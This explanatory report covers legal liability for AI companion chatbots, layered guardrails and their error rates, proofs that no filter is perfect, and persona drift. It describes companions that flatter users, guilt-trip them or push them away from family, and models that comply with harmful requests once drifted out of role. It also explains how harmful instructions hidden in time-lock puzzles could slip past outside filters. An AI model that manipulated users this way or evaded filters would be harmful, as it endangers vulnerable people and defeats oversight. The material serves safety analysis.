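# Developer liability for what AI characters say, and the limits of guardrails

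## How AI characters are made and what it means to answer for them

An AI character, or persona, is a named or described personality that a language model writes as. Some characters come from fiction, some are companions (an invented friend, partner or mentor), and some are general assistants such as ChatGPT, whose patient, helpful manner is a role that OpenAI designed. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit, estimated in 2025 that 52% of American teenagers talk to a companion at least a few times a month (cited in Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025, *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*).

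Some conversations with AI characters have preceded suicides, killings and delusions. Bereaved families, injured users and state governments have sued the companies involved, raising the question of who is responsible when a character's words contribute to harm. Companies use guardrails, meaning any measures against harmful output, including training, filters, age checks and crisis messages. No guardrail catches everything, but under American law that doesn't settle whether a company is liable. A company facing a negligence claim must have taken reasonable care, not perfect care, so neither a bad reply nor the existence of a filter decides whether it was at fault. Under strict product liability, the company's care is irrelevant, and the question is whether the product was defective. The answer depends largely on what a better safeguard would have caught and what it would have cost.

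### From a description to a reply

A student on a companion platform might invent Bram Okker, a lighthouse keeper on a North Sea island in the 1890s who is gruff, lonely and suspicious of people from the mainland. The student is then the character creator. *character book*, Character.AI's guide for character creators, describes a quick mode for creating characters that takes less than a minute and an advanced mode with more powerful tools.

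The student writes only a description of Bram. Bram's sentences come from a language model that another party, the model supplier, trained long before. The supplier first trained the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, which is why it can talk about lamp oil and fog signals. Further training taught it to behave as a helpful assistant and decline certain requests.

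The platform operator, the company that offers Bram to the public, puts the description into a system prompt, which is hidden text that tells the model whom to play and how to behave. Operators can also add their own rules. Platforms differ in which of the student's words they send to the model. Storychat, for instance, sends the description, the opening message, the scenario and the example dialogues, and it sends a "lorebook" entry only when a keyword comes up. It never sends the short biography that visitors see, so a public profile could describe Bram as kind and supportive even if nothing in the text sent to the model does.

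The model itself retains nothing between replies. For every turn the platform sends it the system prompt, as much of the past conversation as fits, any stored notes about the user (the platform's "memory") and the newest message. Suppose a user who has talked to Bram every night for a month writes that her sister has invited her for the weekend. The model calculates a probability for every token, meaning a word or a fragment of one, that could come next. After "You should", the word "go" might get 60% and "stay" 25% (the figures are invented). The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again until the reply is complete. If $c$ is the system prompt, $h$ the history and memory, and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ the tokens of the reply, then

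$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c,h)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t \mid c,h,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

If "stay" appears early in the reply, it changes the probability of every later token, and Bram may go on to explain why the sister cannot be trusted. The same message might have produced the opposite advice on another night. The student wanted a moody lighthouse keeper, and the supplier wanted a helpful assistant. Nobody wrote or approved Bram's words, but four parties contributed to them.

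| Party | What it controls in Bram's case |
|---|---|
| Model supplier | Training data, the model's default behaviour, the requests it declines |
| Platform operator | The final system prompt, memory, filters, age limits, warnings, advertising |
| Character creator | Bram's description, opening message and example dialogues |
| User | The messages, and so a large part of the history that the model reads |

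One company often fills several of these roles. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT, runs the service and designs the default persona, so the only other party is the user.

How much of a character's behaviour comes from the description, and how much from the model underneath? Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, ran an experiment on this. They froze 40 stories partway through, had six language models play the characters from there, and picked out 3,846 moments at which a character made a choice with consequences. At each one they ran the choice again with the persona stripped down to a name, a location and factual memories. A separate model graded every action on a five-step scale, from yielding to crossing a line by force, threat or deception. Their working assumption was that two factors multiply:

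$$P(a \mid c,h)\;\propto\; R(a,c,h)\times D(a,h).$$

The left side is the probability that the model, playing persona $c$ after history $h$, takes action $a$. It is proportional to the product on the right, where $R$ is how strongly the role calls for that action and $D$ is how readily the model produces it by default, whatever the persona.

On about three choices in four, the model's default already fell within what the persona allowed. The persona demonstrably changed the grade of the action on fewer than one choice in five, and on one in six the model stopped short of what the persona would have done. But when a persona called for crossing a line, the character crossed it four times in five under five of the six models. These results make it hard for a supplier to attribute everything to the student's description, or for someone who writes a ruthless character to attribute everything to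 the model.

The experiment's results apply only partly to companions. Its characters dealt with one another, not with a vulnerable person, and acting cautiously in a plot is different from talking safely with a user. Language models are also prone to sycophancy, which means flattering and agreeing with the user. Knox and colleagues cite an evaluation that found it in roughly 58% of tested interactions across major models. A model that avoids drastic action in a story might still agree with a lonely user that her sister is against her.

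Models also don't always stay in their assigned role. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one-line role prompts as superficially effective but likely to fail over many turns or when the scenario changes. In tests for *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.3 70B often adopted a human identity immediately but still seemed aware of the role-play when asked directly.

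### The harms at issue

The harms fall into five broad kinds, and most examples are allegations that no court has tested. The most familiar kind is self-harm. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence over the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI has said that it banned the shooter's account in June 2025 and that the shooter then opened another. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for the company's failure to alert the police.

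Delusion and dependence tend to build up over many conversations. In a suit summarised in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to harm himself. Another harm is sexual content with minors. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Megan Garcia alleges that chatbots on Character.AI drew her 14-year-old son into sexual roleplay before his suicide (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*).

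False statements about real people harm someone outside the conversation. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI after a journalist using ChatGPT received a false statement that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A state court ruled for OpenAI in 2025.

A list of outcomes gives a developer little idea of what to change. Knox and colleagues start instead from the traits of the companions. They count a person as harmed if that person is worse off overall than they would be without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. Under the second comparison, a companion that does its user good on balance can still harm that user if a better design would have kept the benefit and avoided the damage.

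They analyse four traits in detail:

- Relationships with companions have no natural endpoint. Human friends move away or die, while Bram is there every night, and some users report guilt at the thought of deleting a companion.
- Companions are vulnerable to "product sunsetting". A company closes or alters a character and its users grieve, as some did when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its main interface.
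- Some companions show high attachment anxiety, which means neediness or jealousy. In one analysis of popular companions, users who said goodbye commonly received guilt appeals or other manipulative replies.
- Companions that express fear or suffering lead people to protect them. In a randomised experiment, participants left a small robot switched on more often when it objected to being turned off.

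Fourteen further traits get shorter treatment. Some are abilities that no human partner has: conducting many relationships in parallel, computing at great speed, remembering exactly, and sustaining a display of emotion that does not match the system's internal state. Companions can also be edited and copied, and they are liable to become obsolete. Two more traits are sycophancy and unconditional amiability, which means remaining warm even when disagreeing. Other traits may harm a user's relationships with other people. These include clumsiness in groups, tolerance of subordination, tolerance of abuse and, more surprisingly, the ability to offer healthier relationships than humans can. The last trait, persuasiveness, mainly concerns society at large.

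Knox and colleagues attribute the traits to eight common causes, including commercial incentives, short design cycles, training data full of jealous lovers, and systems that companies optimise for engagement. Most of these lie with the supplier or the operator, but users also contribute, because some choose possessive characters on purpose.

The catalogue is explicitly a set of hypotheses. It draws its traits from real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, and includes any judged plausibly harmful. Developers can use it to decide what to test for, but it cannot show that any trait caused a particular injury. The sunsetting trait also complicates the simple safety policy of withdrawing or sharply altering a dangerous character, because doing so may hurt people who have grown attached to it.

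### What a plaintiff must prove

Most of the private suits over injuries rest on tort law, which lets an injured person recover money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. A plaintiff who claims negligence must prove that each of four elements is more likely than not: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care; it breached that duty by acting less carefully than a reasonable company would have; the breach caused the injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it and was a foreseeable result; and the plaintiff suffered damage of a kind that courts compensate.

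In strict product liability, the plaintiff must show that the defendant supplied a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the damage, but need not show that the defendant was careless. A product can be defective because its design is dangerous or because its warnings are missing or inadequate. Courts judge a design by what consumers expect or by whether a safer design was reasonable. If Bram's user came to harm, her lawyers might argue in negligence that the operator should have tested how its characters respond when users mention their families. In strict liability, they would argue that a companion able to talk a user out of seeing her sister is defective, however carefully the operator tested it.

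Knox and colleagues thought in 2025 that plaintiffs could plausibly claim lack of reasonable care, a defective product or a failure to warn, but doubted they would succeed. Courts had mostly rejected similar suits against makers of video games, fast food and social media. Defendants won by blaming the plaintiff's existing propensities, by arguing that suicide or crime was not foreseeable enough, or by calling the risk too obvious to need a warning. Failure-to-warn claims had recently done better, at least where a company knew of the danger and did nothing. It is still hard to recover damages for purely emotional harm. If Bram only isolated and depressed his user, she would have a much weaker claim than someone with a physical injury, even though isolation may be the more likely result.

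Developers' legal duty to users is also contested. No federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for or guard against harm to children, according to *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for one. For now, plaintiffs must persuade judges that the general duty of care covers what a chatbot tells its users.

### What counts as a finding of liability

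A lawsuit opens with a complaint, which contains only allegations. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, known in California's state courts as a demurrer. The judge then assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. OpenAI has filed such a motion in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it had no means of knowing the shooter's plans and no legal duty to warn anyone. A judge who denies such a motion has not found any of the allegations true, but the plaintiff may then go on to discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents and testimony.

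A settlement is a contract that ends the dispute, often on confidential terms and without any ruling on fault. Afterwards the plaintiff may dismiss the case "with prejudice", which bars a second suit over the same claims. Such a dismissal doesn't necessarily mean the plaintiff lost in court. Garcia's suit against Character.AI ended this way in October 2026 as part of a settlement. A judgment is the court's own decision. It follows a trial, unless the important facts are not in real dispute and the court decides the case without one. This is called summary judgment, and it is how Walters lost to OpenAI.

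In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, Moen (2026) reported that as of 25 October 2026 no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Moen writes on an app maker's website but works from federal dockets and attorneys general's publications. Many private suits against OpenAI are instead part of a coordinated proceeding in California's state courts, and more were still being filed that month. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October, eight of them from state attorneys general. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reported that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy the same week, after the lawsuits and significant revenue struggles.

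No finding of liability had emerged by 5 December 2026 either. CP24 reported that on 3 December the federal judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases had ordered the release of most of the shooter's chat logs, except the passages on weapons and explosives. The order concerns public access to the logs, and the negligence claims are still undecided.

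## How guardrails work and why none catches everything

Whether a company took reasonable care depends partly on what its safeguards could have caught. ChatGPT's safeguards, which OpenAI has described in a series of posts, work in layers, and each layer checks different information. If the woman who talks to Bram every night writes to him, "I won't be here when the boats come back in spring," she may be moving house, adding to the story or thinking about suicide.

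### The layers a message passes through

The first safeguard is the model's training, which happens before she types anything. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to refuse self-harm instructions, acknowledge the user's feelings and steer the user towards help. GPT-5 added a method OpenAI calls safe completions, in which the model gives a partial or general answer when a detailed one could be dangerous. A trained model can draw on everything it reads, including Bram's description and as much of the month's history as fits in its context window. But training only makes a kind, alert answer to the line about the boats more likely, and a bad answer is still possible.

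Training also becomes less reliable as a conversation gets longer, a problem related to persona drift. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly points to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, gives an answer that violates its safeguards. New training can introduce faults as well. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and admitted it had not caught the problem before launch.

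The platform operator can add rules to the system prompt, for instance that Bram must step out of character if a user seems to be in danger. The model processes such a rule as more text, which competes with the student's description of a gruff, lonely man and with everything the user has written. Nothing in the rule itself checks that the model follows it. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports a small test of this kind of safeguard on five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model received a few hostile prompts with no added defence, then with safety rules in the system prompt, then with the rules and a keyword filter. Every model produced some harmful output even in the condition where it performed best.

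Written rules can also fail in ordinary use. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings, prompts and classifiers for users aged 13 to 17. Under OpenAI's published rules, the model must not suggest that it has personal feelings for a young user. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, Common Sense Media's testing arm ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT still talked like a friend when testers treated it like a person. The institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, but says it keeps full control over what it publishes.

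An input classifier scores the user's message. Suppose it gives the line about the boats 0.3 for suicide risk, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the operator has set the threshold for action at 0.5. The system does nothing. With a threshold of 0.2 it would act, but it would also act on many song lyrics and farewell notes to colleagues. OpenAI runs classifiers on text, images and audio in real time. Instead of refusing a flagged message, a system can pass a sensitive conversation to a model that handles such topics more safely.

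An input classifier's main weakness is that a single message may reveal very little. A user might mention despair on Monday and ask an innocent-looking question in a new chat on Thursday. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious concerns. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in company tests the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so they can contain mistakes.

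An output classifier has the advantage of judging what the model actually wrote. ChatGPT automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as breaking the safety rules, with stricter protection for minors and people who have not logged in. OpenAI has acknowledged that some content that should have been blocked got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious it was. Other harmful replies may fall outside every category the classifier checks for. If Bram answers, "Then stay with me tonight, the mainland never understood you", he gives no instructions and makes no threat. The sentence is harmful because of its effect on a lonely woman who has just been invited to her sister's, and a classifier that looks only for forbidden kinds of wording would miss it.

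Age checks determine which version of the other layers a user gets. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The estimate draws on the account's age, the hours and patterns of use, the topics of conversation and the user's stated age. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version can verify their age to leave it, according to OpenAI's help page, but a child who registers as an adult may never be placed in it. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested adult-registered accounts over many days, and none switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

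If the system does recognise a crisis, the user sees a crisis message. ChatGPT refers people in the United States to the 988 hotline and people in Britain to Samaritans. The model itself makes the referral, so a model that misreads the line about the boats also fails to offer the number. After the teen launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the Youth AI Safety Institute judged warranted. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no alert reached the parent. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

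OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name a friend or relative for the system to alert. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and a small team reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers agree, the contact gets a brief message that includes none of the chat. The feature doesn't help users who haven't set it up, and these may include many of the most isolated.

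Human reviewers are the last layer, and they can weigh context that a score does not capture. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which trained staff read a flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or escalate the case, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

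Reviewers generally see only what the system has been set to look for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, while some users were losing touch with reality, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not yet search for signs of self-harm or distress. Staffing also limits review. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. Even a correct decision to ban someone may not keep them out. OpenAI says the Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second account after the company banned the first.

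Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this layer works. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for that number. The referrals could have been carefully selected from thousands of flags, or they could be a small part of what reviewers should have passed on. OpenAI plans to begin regular reports in early 2027.

### How small error rates add up

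A classifier can be right almost all the time and still be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. In an invented example, a service has 100 million conversations a week, 0.1% of which involve a crisis. Its classifier catches 95% of the crises and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| No crisis | 999,000 | 98,901,000 | 99,900,000 |
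| Total | 1,094,000 | 98,906,000 | 100,000,000 |

The classifier misses 5,000 people in crisis every week. It also flags nearly a million harmless conversations, so only about 9% of its flags are right. If $p$ is the share of conversations that involve a crisis, $r$ the share of crises that the classifier catches (its recall) and $f$ the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right (its precision) is

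$$\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}=\frac{0.001\times 0.95}{0.001\times 0.95+0.999\times 0.01}\approx 0.087.$$

This happens because $p$ is small. Crises are so rare that 1% of the other conversations is about ten times the number of crises. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

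Suppose the operator raises the threshold, so the classifier wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations but catches only 80% of crises. False flags drop to 99,900 and about 44% of flags are right, but the number of missed crises rises from 5,000 to 20,000. The better setting depends on what happens after a flag. Showing a user an unnecessary hotline number does little harm, but an unnecessary visit from the police could do real harm.

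Reading every flag at the first setting would take nearly 2,200 reviewers, each handling 500 conversations a week. An operator could add a second automatic check before the human review. If it had the same error rates as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would pass on 90,250 real crises and only 9,990 false alarms, and about 200 reviewers could read them all. But the system would now miss 9,750 crises, because each check misses some.

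Errors also build up over time. Suppose that each reply has a 0.1% chance of being seriously wrong. If failures are independent, meaning that one has no bearing on the next, the chance of at least one in 1,000 replies is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.63.$$

Someone who sends an AI companion 30 messages a night would get 1,000 replies in just over a month. On this calculation, most such users would get at least one seriously bad reply.

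But failures aren't independent, and this can change the answer in either direction. Some conversations are much riskier than others. Suppose that 1% of conversations have a failure rate of 10% per reply and the rest have none. The average is still 0.1%, yet after 1,000 replies each, only 1% of conversations contain a failure, and each of those contains about 100. The total number of bad replies is the same as before, but they all go to a small group, who may well be the most vulnerable users. A bad reply also becomes part of the conversation history. Once Bram has told his user to stay away from her sister, that advice is in the model's input for every later reply, and the model may produce more like it.

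Layers can also miss the same messages. If three layers each miss 10% of dangerous messages and their misses are unrelated, only one dangerous message in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they all miss the same messages, one in ten does. The line about the boats could defeat the model's training, the classifier and the crisis message together, because each depends on recognising what an ambiguous sentence means. A company therefore can't multiply the layers' error rates to get the whole system's error rate, and has to test the layers together in long conversations.

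### What OpenAI has measured

The best-known real figures date from 27 October 2025, when OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of distress in a given week. It also published test scores for two versions of GPT-5, one released in August and an update deployed on 3 October. Each score is the share of replies that an automatic grader rated as meeting the company's own standards, based on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per category.

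| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Compliance, August version | Compliance, October version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so the 0.15% with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent came to over a million people a week (Dataconomy, 2025). OpenAI claimed over a billion weekly users by September 2026. If the share had stayed the same, the group would have grown to about 1.5 million people a week, but OpenAI's later updates have not included a new estimate. The three groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that conversations this rare are difficult to detect and count.

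The 9% failure rate on the suicide test can't be applied to those million people, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to draw out bad replies. It states that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. For real use, it gave only a relative figure, estimating that the update had cut replies falling short of its standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the category. Without the starting rate, nobody outside the company can tell how many bad replies remained.

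The choice of test cases also affects the comparison between versions. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The older version was bound to score badly on them, so the jump from 27% to 92% probably overstates the improvement in everyday use. Some improvement still seems real. On a separate set of difficult self-harm cases, the share of acceptable replies rose from 87.4% to 93.3% where users expressed intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% where they asked for instructions. Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. The seven weeks between the two versions may matter to a plaintiff as much as the scores, since they suggest how quickly the company could make a safer model once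 it set out to.

The clinicians agreed on what a good reply looks like in only 71% to 77% of cases. Part of any measured error rate therefore reflects their disagreement, and a company can't train a classifier to agree with experts more often than experts agree with one another.

OpenAI's figures from May 2026 are harder to interpret because they are improvements on rates that the company did not publish. It reported that safe replies in long conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Where the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the gains were 39% and 52%, respectively. A 50% gain could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 10% to 15%.

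### Why better engineering can't remove every error

For some rules, no guardrail can be perfect, no matter how well a company builds it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves this with tools from the theory of computation.

They define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. A guard is any program that reads a prompt and a reply and always reaches a verdict, block or pass. It may be a list of banned words or another language model. The guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can take any text at all and correctly determine, in a finite time, whether the policy forbids it. The theorem concerns a model that could produce any finite piece of text:

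- An exact guard is possible for every decidable policy and for no other.
- For an undecidable policy, any guard will misjudge infinitely many outputs, and a guard that lets nothing forbidden through will also block infinitely many permitted ones.

If an algorithm can decide the policy, that algorithm can serve as the guard, which proves one half of the first statement. For the other half, suppose that someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a certain text. They can try prompts and random choices one after another until the model produces that text. The search must end, because the model can produce any text. They then run the guard on the prompt and the text, and its output is the answer. The search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy, so an undecidable policy can't have an exact guard.

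The proof of the second statement is by contradiction. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could list them all and attach the list as a correction. The corrected guard would be exact, which is impossible, so the guard must make infinitely many mistakes.

A ban on certain phrases is decidable, because a simple program can check every reply for them. A student who wants Bram never to say "internet" can therefore have a perfect guard for that. But a ban on computer programs that would ever perform a harmful action, such as deleting a user's files, is undecidable, which means no algorithm can enforce it correctly in every case. For any program, someone could write a second one that simulates the first and deletes the files if the first ever finishes. The second program is harmful exactly when the first one finishes, so a perfect guard against harmful programs could be used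 to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that in every case. Amer and colleagues prove a similar result for a policy that forbids all false statements of arithmetic and no true ones.

The most important rule for Bram, to say nothing that would lead a vulnerable person to harm, doesn't fit neatly into either case. Amer and colleagues prove that such a policy is undecidable for an idealised listener who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No human being is like that, and they state that the result is not a theorem about persuasion. In practice, a problem arises before undecidability matters, because the theorem takes the set of forbidden outputs as given and nobody has written that set down for a companion. The same sentence about a sister might be cruel to one user and good advice to another.

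Real chatbots also stop after a certain length. The number of possible replies is then finite, so an exact guard exists in principle, even if only as a table with a verdict for each reply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible replies of 100 tokens, too many for anyone to check one by one. The theorem doesn't rule out a quicker way to judge replies under a particular policy. Amer and colleagues show that, for an undecidable policy, no single method can produce the right guard for every length limit.

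The theorem also doesn't set a minimum average error rate, because infinitely many mistakes can all fall on texts that almost never occur. Suppose a finite set of replies accounts for 99.9% of what a chatbot writes. A guard could pass the permitted replies in that set and block everything else. It would let nothing forbidden through and would wrongly block less than 0.1% of replies. The hard part in practice would be judging each reply in the set correctly. Determined users sometimes get past filters, and a low average error rate is a poor guide to how often they will succeed.

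Exact enforcement is easier when the harm is an action that software can intercept. A monitor that can check and block every command an AI system issues can perfectly enforce a ban on deleting files, even though no guard could determine from a program's text whether it would try to delete them. An AI companion mostly delivers words, which affect users when they read them, so there is usually no later step to intercept.

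Amer and colleagues conclude that a rule against harmful meanings or effects is better written as a tolerated error rate than as "never", and that it should name the kind of use and adversary it assumes. They also argue that a human approval step isn't enough by itself, because the reviewer needs the information, time and authority to overrule the system. Finally, they argue that a company can't escape responsibility by promising perfection or by pointing out that perfection is impossible. This last argument is ethical and doesn't follow from the theorem, but it fits the negligence standard of reasonable care.

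### Why an outside filter may not be able to keep up

Even where a perfect filter exists, it may take too long to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that sit outside a model and can't inspect its internal workings in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They assume that a prompt filter runs much faster than the model. Otherwise the operator could use the filter in place of the model, and would then need a way to check the filter.

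Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are locked messages that a sender can make quickly but that nobody else can open without a set amount of computing. In the best-known version, opening the message requires the value of

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n,$$

the remainder when $r$, squared $t$ times in succession, is divided by $n$. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so adding more computers doesn't help. The sender knows the two prime numbers that multiply to give $n$, which provides a shortcut. If $t$ is large enough, the model has time to finish the calculation and the filter doesn't.

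Ball and colleagues then describe a model that opens time-lock puzzles and follows the instructions inside, along with harmful prompts that contain these puzzles but look ordinary. If the puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, a filter much faster than the model can't distinguish the harmful prompts from innocent ones, so it must let both through or block both. A second theorem covers filters that read the model's replies. For any model, there is another whose replies are harmful by some standard that efficient filters can't compute. No efficient filter can distinguish the second model's replies from the first's, even if it runs for longer than the model itself.

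These theorems show that such models can exist, not that ChatGPT or any companion is one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof behaves in a contrived way, but they point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. The result has little bearing on Bram's user, who writes an ambiguous sentence and isn't hiding anything from the filter. It matters more for how companies divide the work. A platform operator that rents a model usually can't see inside it and has to rely on outside filters. The theorems give a reason to doubt that such filters can fully make up for poor judgment in the model, and only the supplier can train the model.

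### What happens when a filter gets more chances

Dutt and colleagues tested how much extra filtering helps by letting filters call a model up to 1, 4, 16 or 64 times for each prompt. The simplest filter collected several candidate replies, scored each for suspicious words and chose the one with the lowest score. The prompts came from a set of disguised cybersecurity requests and a public collection of unsafe prompts. A separate keyword rule then labelled the chosen reply as harmful or safe.

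The simplest filter, used with the largest of the three models in the table of results, a version of Nvidia's Nemotron, let through harmful replies to 24% of prompts when it had one try, 12% with 16 tries and 9% with 64. With a much smaller Llama model, the rates were 42%, 28% and 26%. More complicated filters also improved a lot with the first extra tries and only a little with later ones. Every combination of model and filter let some harmful replies through.

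Dutt and colleagues attribute the remaining harm to how companies train models to be safe. Much of this training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that is large for good replies and small for bad ones. If the factor is never zero, any reply that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. A filter that samples only a few replies isn't guaranteed to avoid all the bad ones.

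The experiment is weaker evidence for a permanent floor than it may seem. The harmful rate was still falling at 64 tries, and one of the paper's theoretical limits shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows. Keyword rules can mislabel replies, and no human checked the labels. The prompts were also adversarial, so the 9% rate does not estimate how often an ordinary companion user would see harmful replies. Still, the filter prevented well over half of the harmful replies that Nemotron would otherwise have given to those prompts. A filter could easily have reached zero by answering every prompt with the same refusal, but that would have made the model useless.

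## How a character's behaviour changes over a long conversation

Many safety tests score a single reply. The tester sends a question, perhaps after a few lines of fixed dialogue, and a grader checks the answer. Such tests don't reproduce the situation Bram's user is in after a month of evening conversations. By then, the model's input includes thousands of words of old conversation along with her newest message. The model generated much of that text, and she has been reacting to it throughout.

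On 26 August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. It did not say how often they fail or how long an exchange must be before they start to weaken, but the public admission could matter in a later argument about foreseeability.

A related problem is persona drift, in which a model gradually moves away from its intended character during a conversation. Two of the main studies seem at first to contradict each other, because drift made models more dangerous in one and safer in the other.

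### Drifting away from the assistant

In January 2026, Christina Lu and four colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, published *The Assistant Axis*, which measures drift inside the model. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers looked for a pattern in the activations that shows how closely the model keeps to its usual role as a helpful assistant.

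They started with 275 roles, among them consultant, tutor, ghost and oracle. Each role had five system prompts, and each prompt went with the same 240 questions, which made 1,200 answers per role. The model also gave 1,200 answers as its ordinary self. The researchers threw out answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, then averaged the activations over the text of the rest. If $\bar a_0$ is the average for the ordinary assistant and $\bar a_r$ the average for role $r$, and the model fully played $R$ roles, the axis is

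$$v=\bar a_0-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar a_r.$$

Researchers can measure how close a model is to its assistant role by projecting the activations from a reply onto one direction in activation space. This gives a single number, which is higher when the model is closer to that role. Characters such as consultants and reviewers tend to score high, while ghosts and hermits tend to score low. A lonely lighthouse keeper would probably score closer to the hermits.

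Next, the researchers tested three models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the human users. There were 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems of the kind people take to a therapist, and the nature of AI. The tested models had no system prompt, so they began as the plain assistant. They stayed near that starting point when the subject was coding or writing, but all three moved far from it when the subject was emotional problems or the nature of AI, whichever of three other models played the user.

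The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply landed on the axis, so length alone doesn't explain the change. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model near the assistant end, while painful disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. Long companion chats may be risky partly because of what people say in them, and Bram's user rarely makes the kind of request that keeps the model near the assistant end.

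To test whether distance from the assistant role is linked to harmful replies, the researchers opened conversations with each of the 275 roles and followed up with harmful requests. The farther the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied with the harmful request (the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52). Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones. But being far from the assistant role isn't harmful in itself. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far away, and the demon complied more often.

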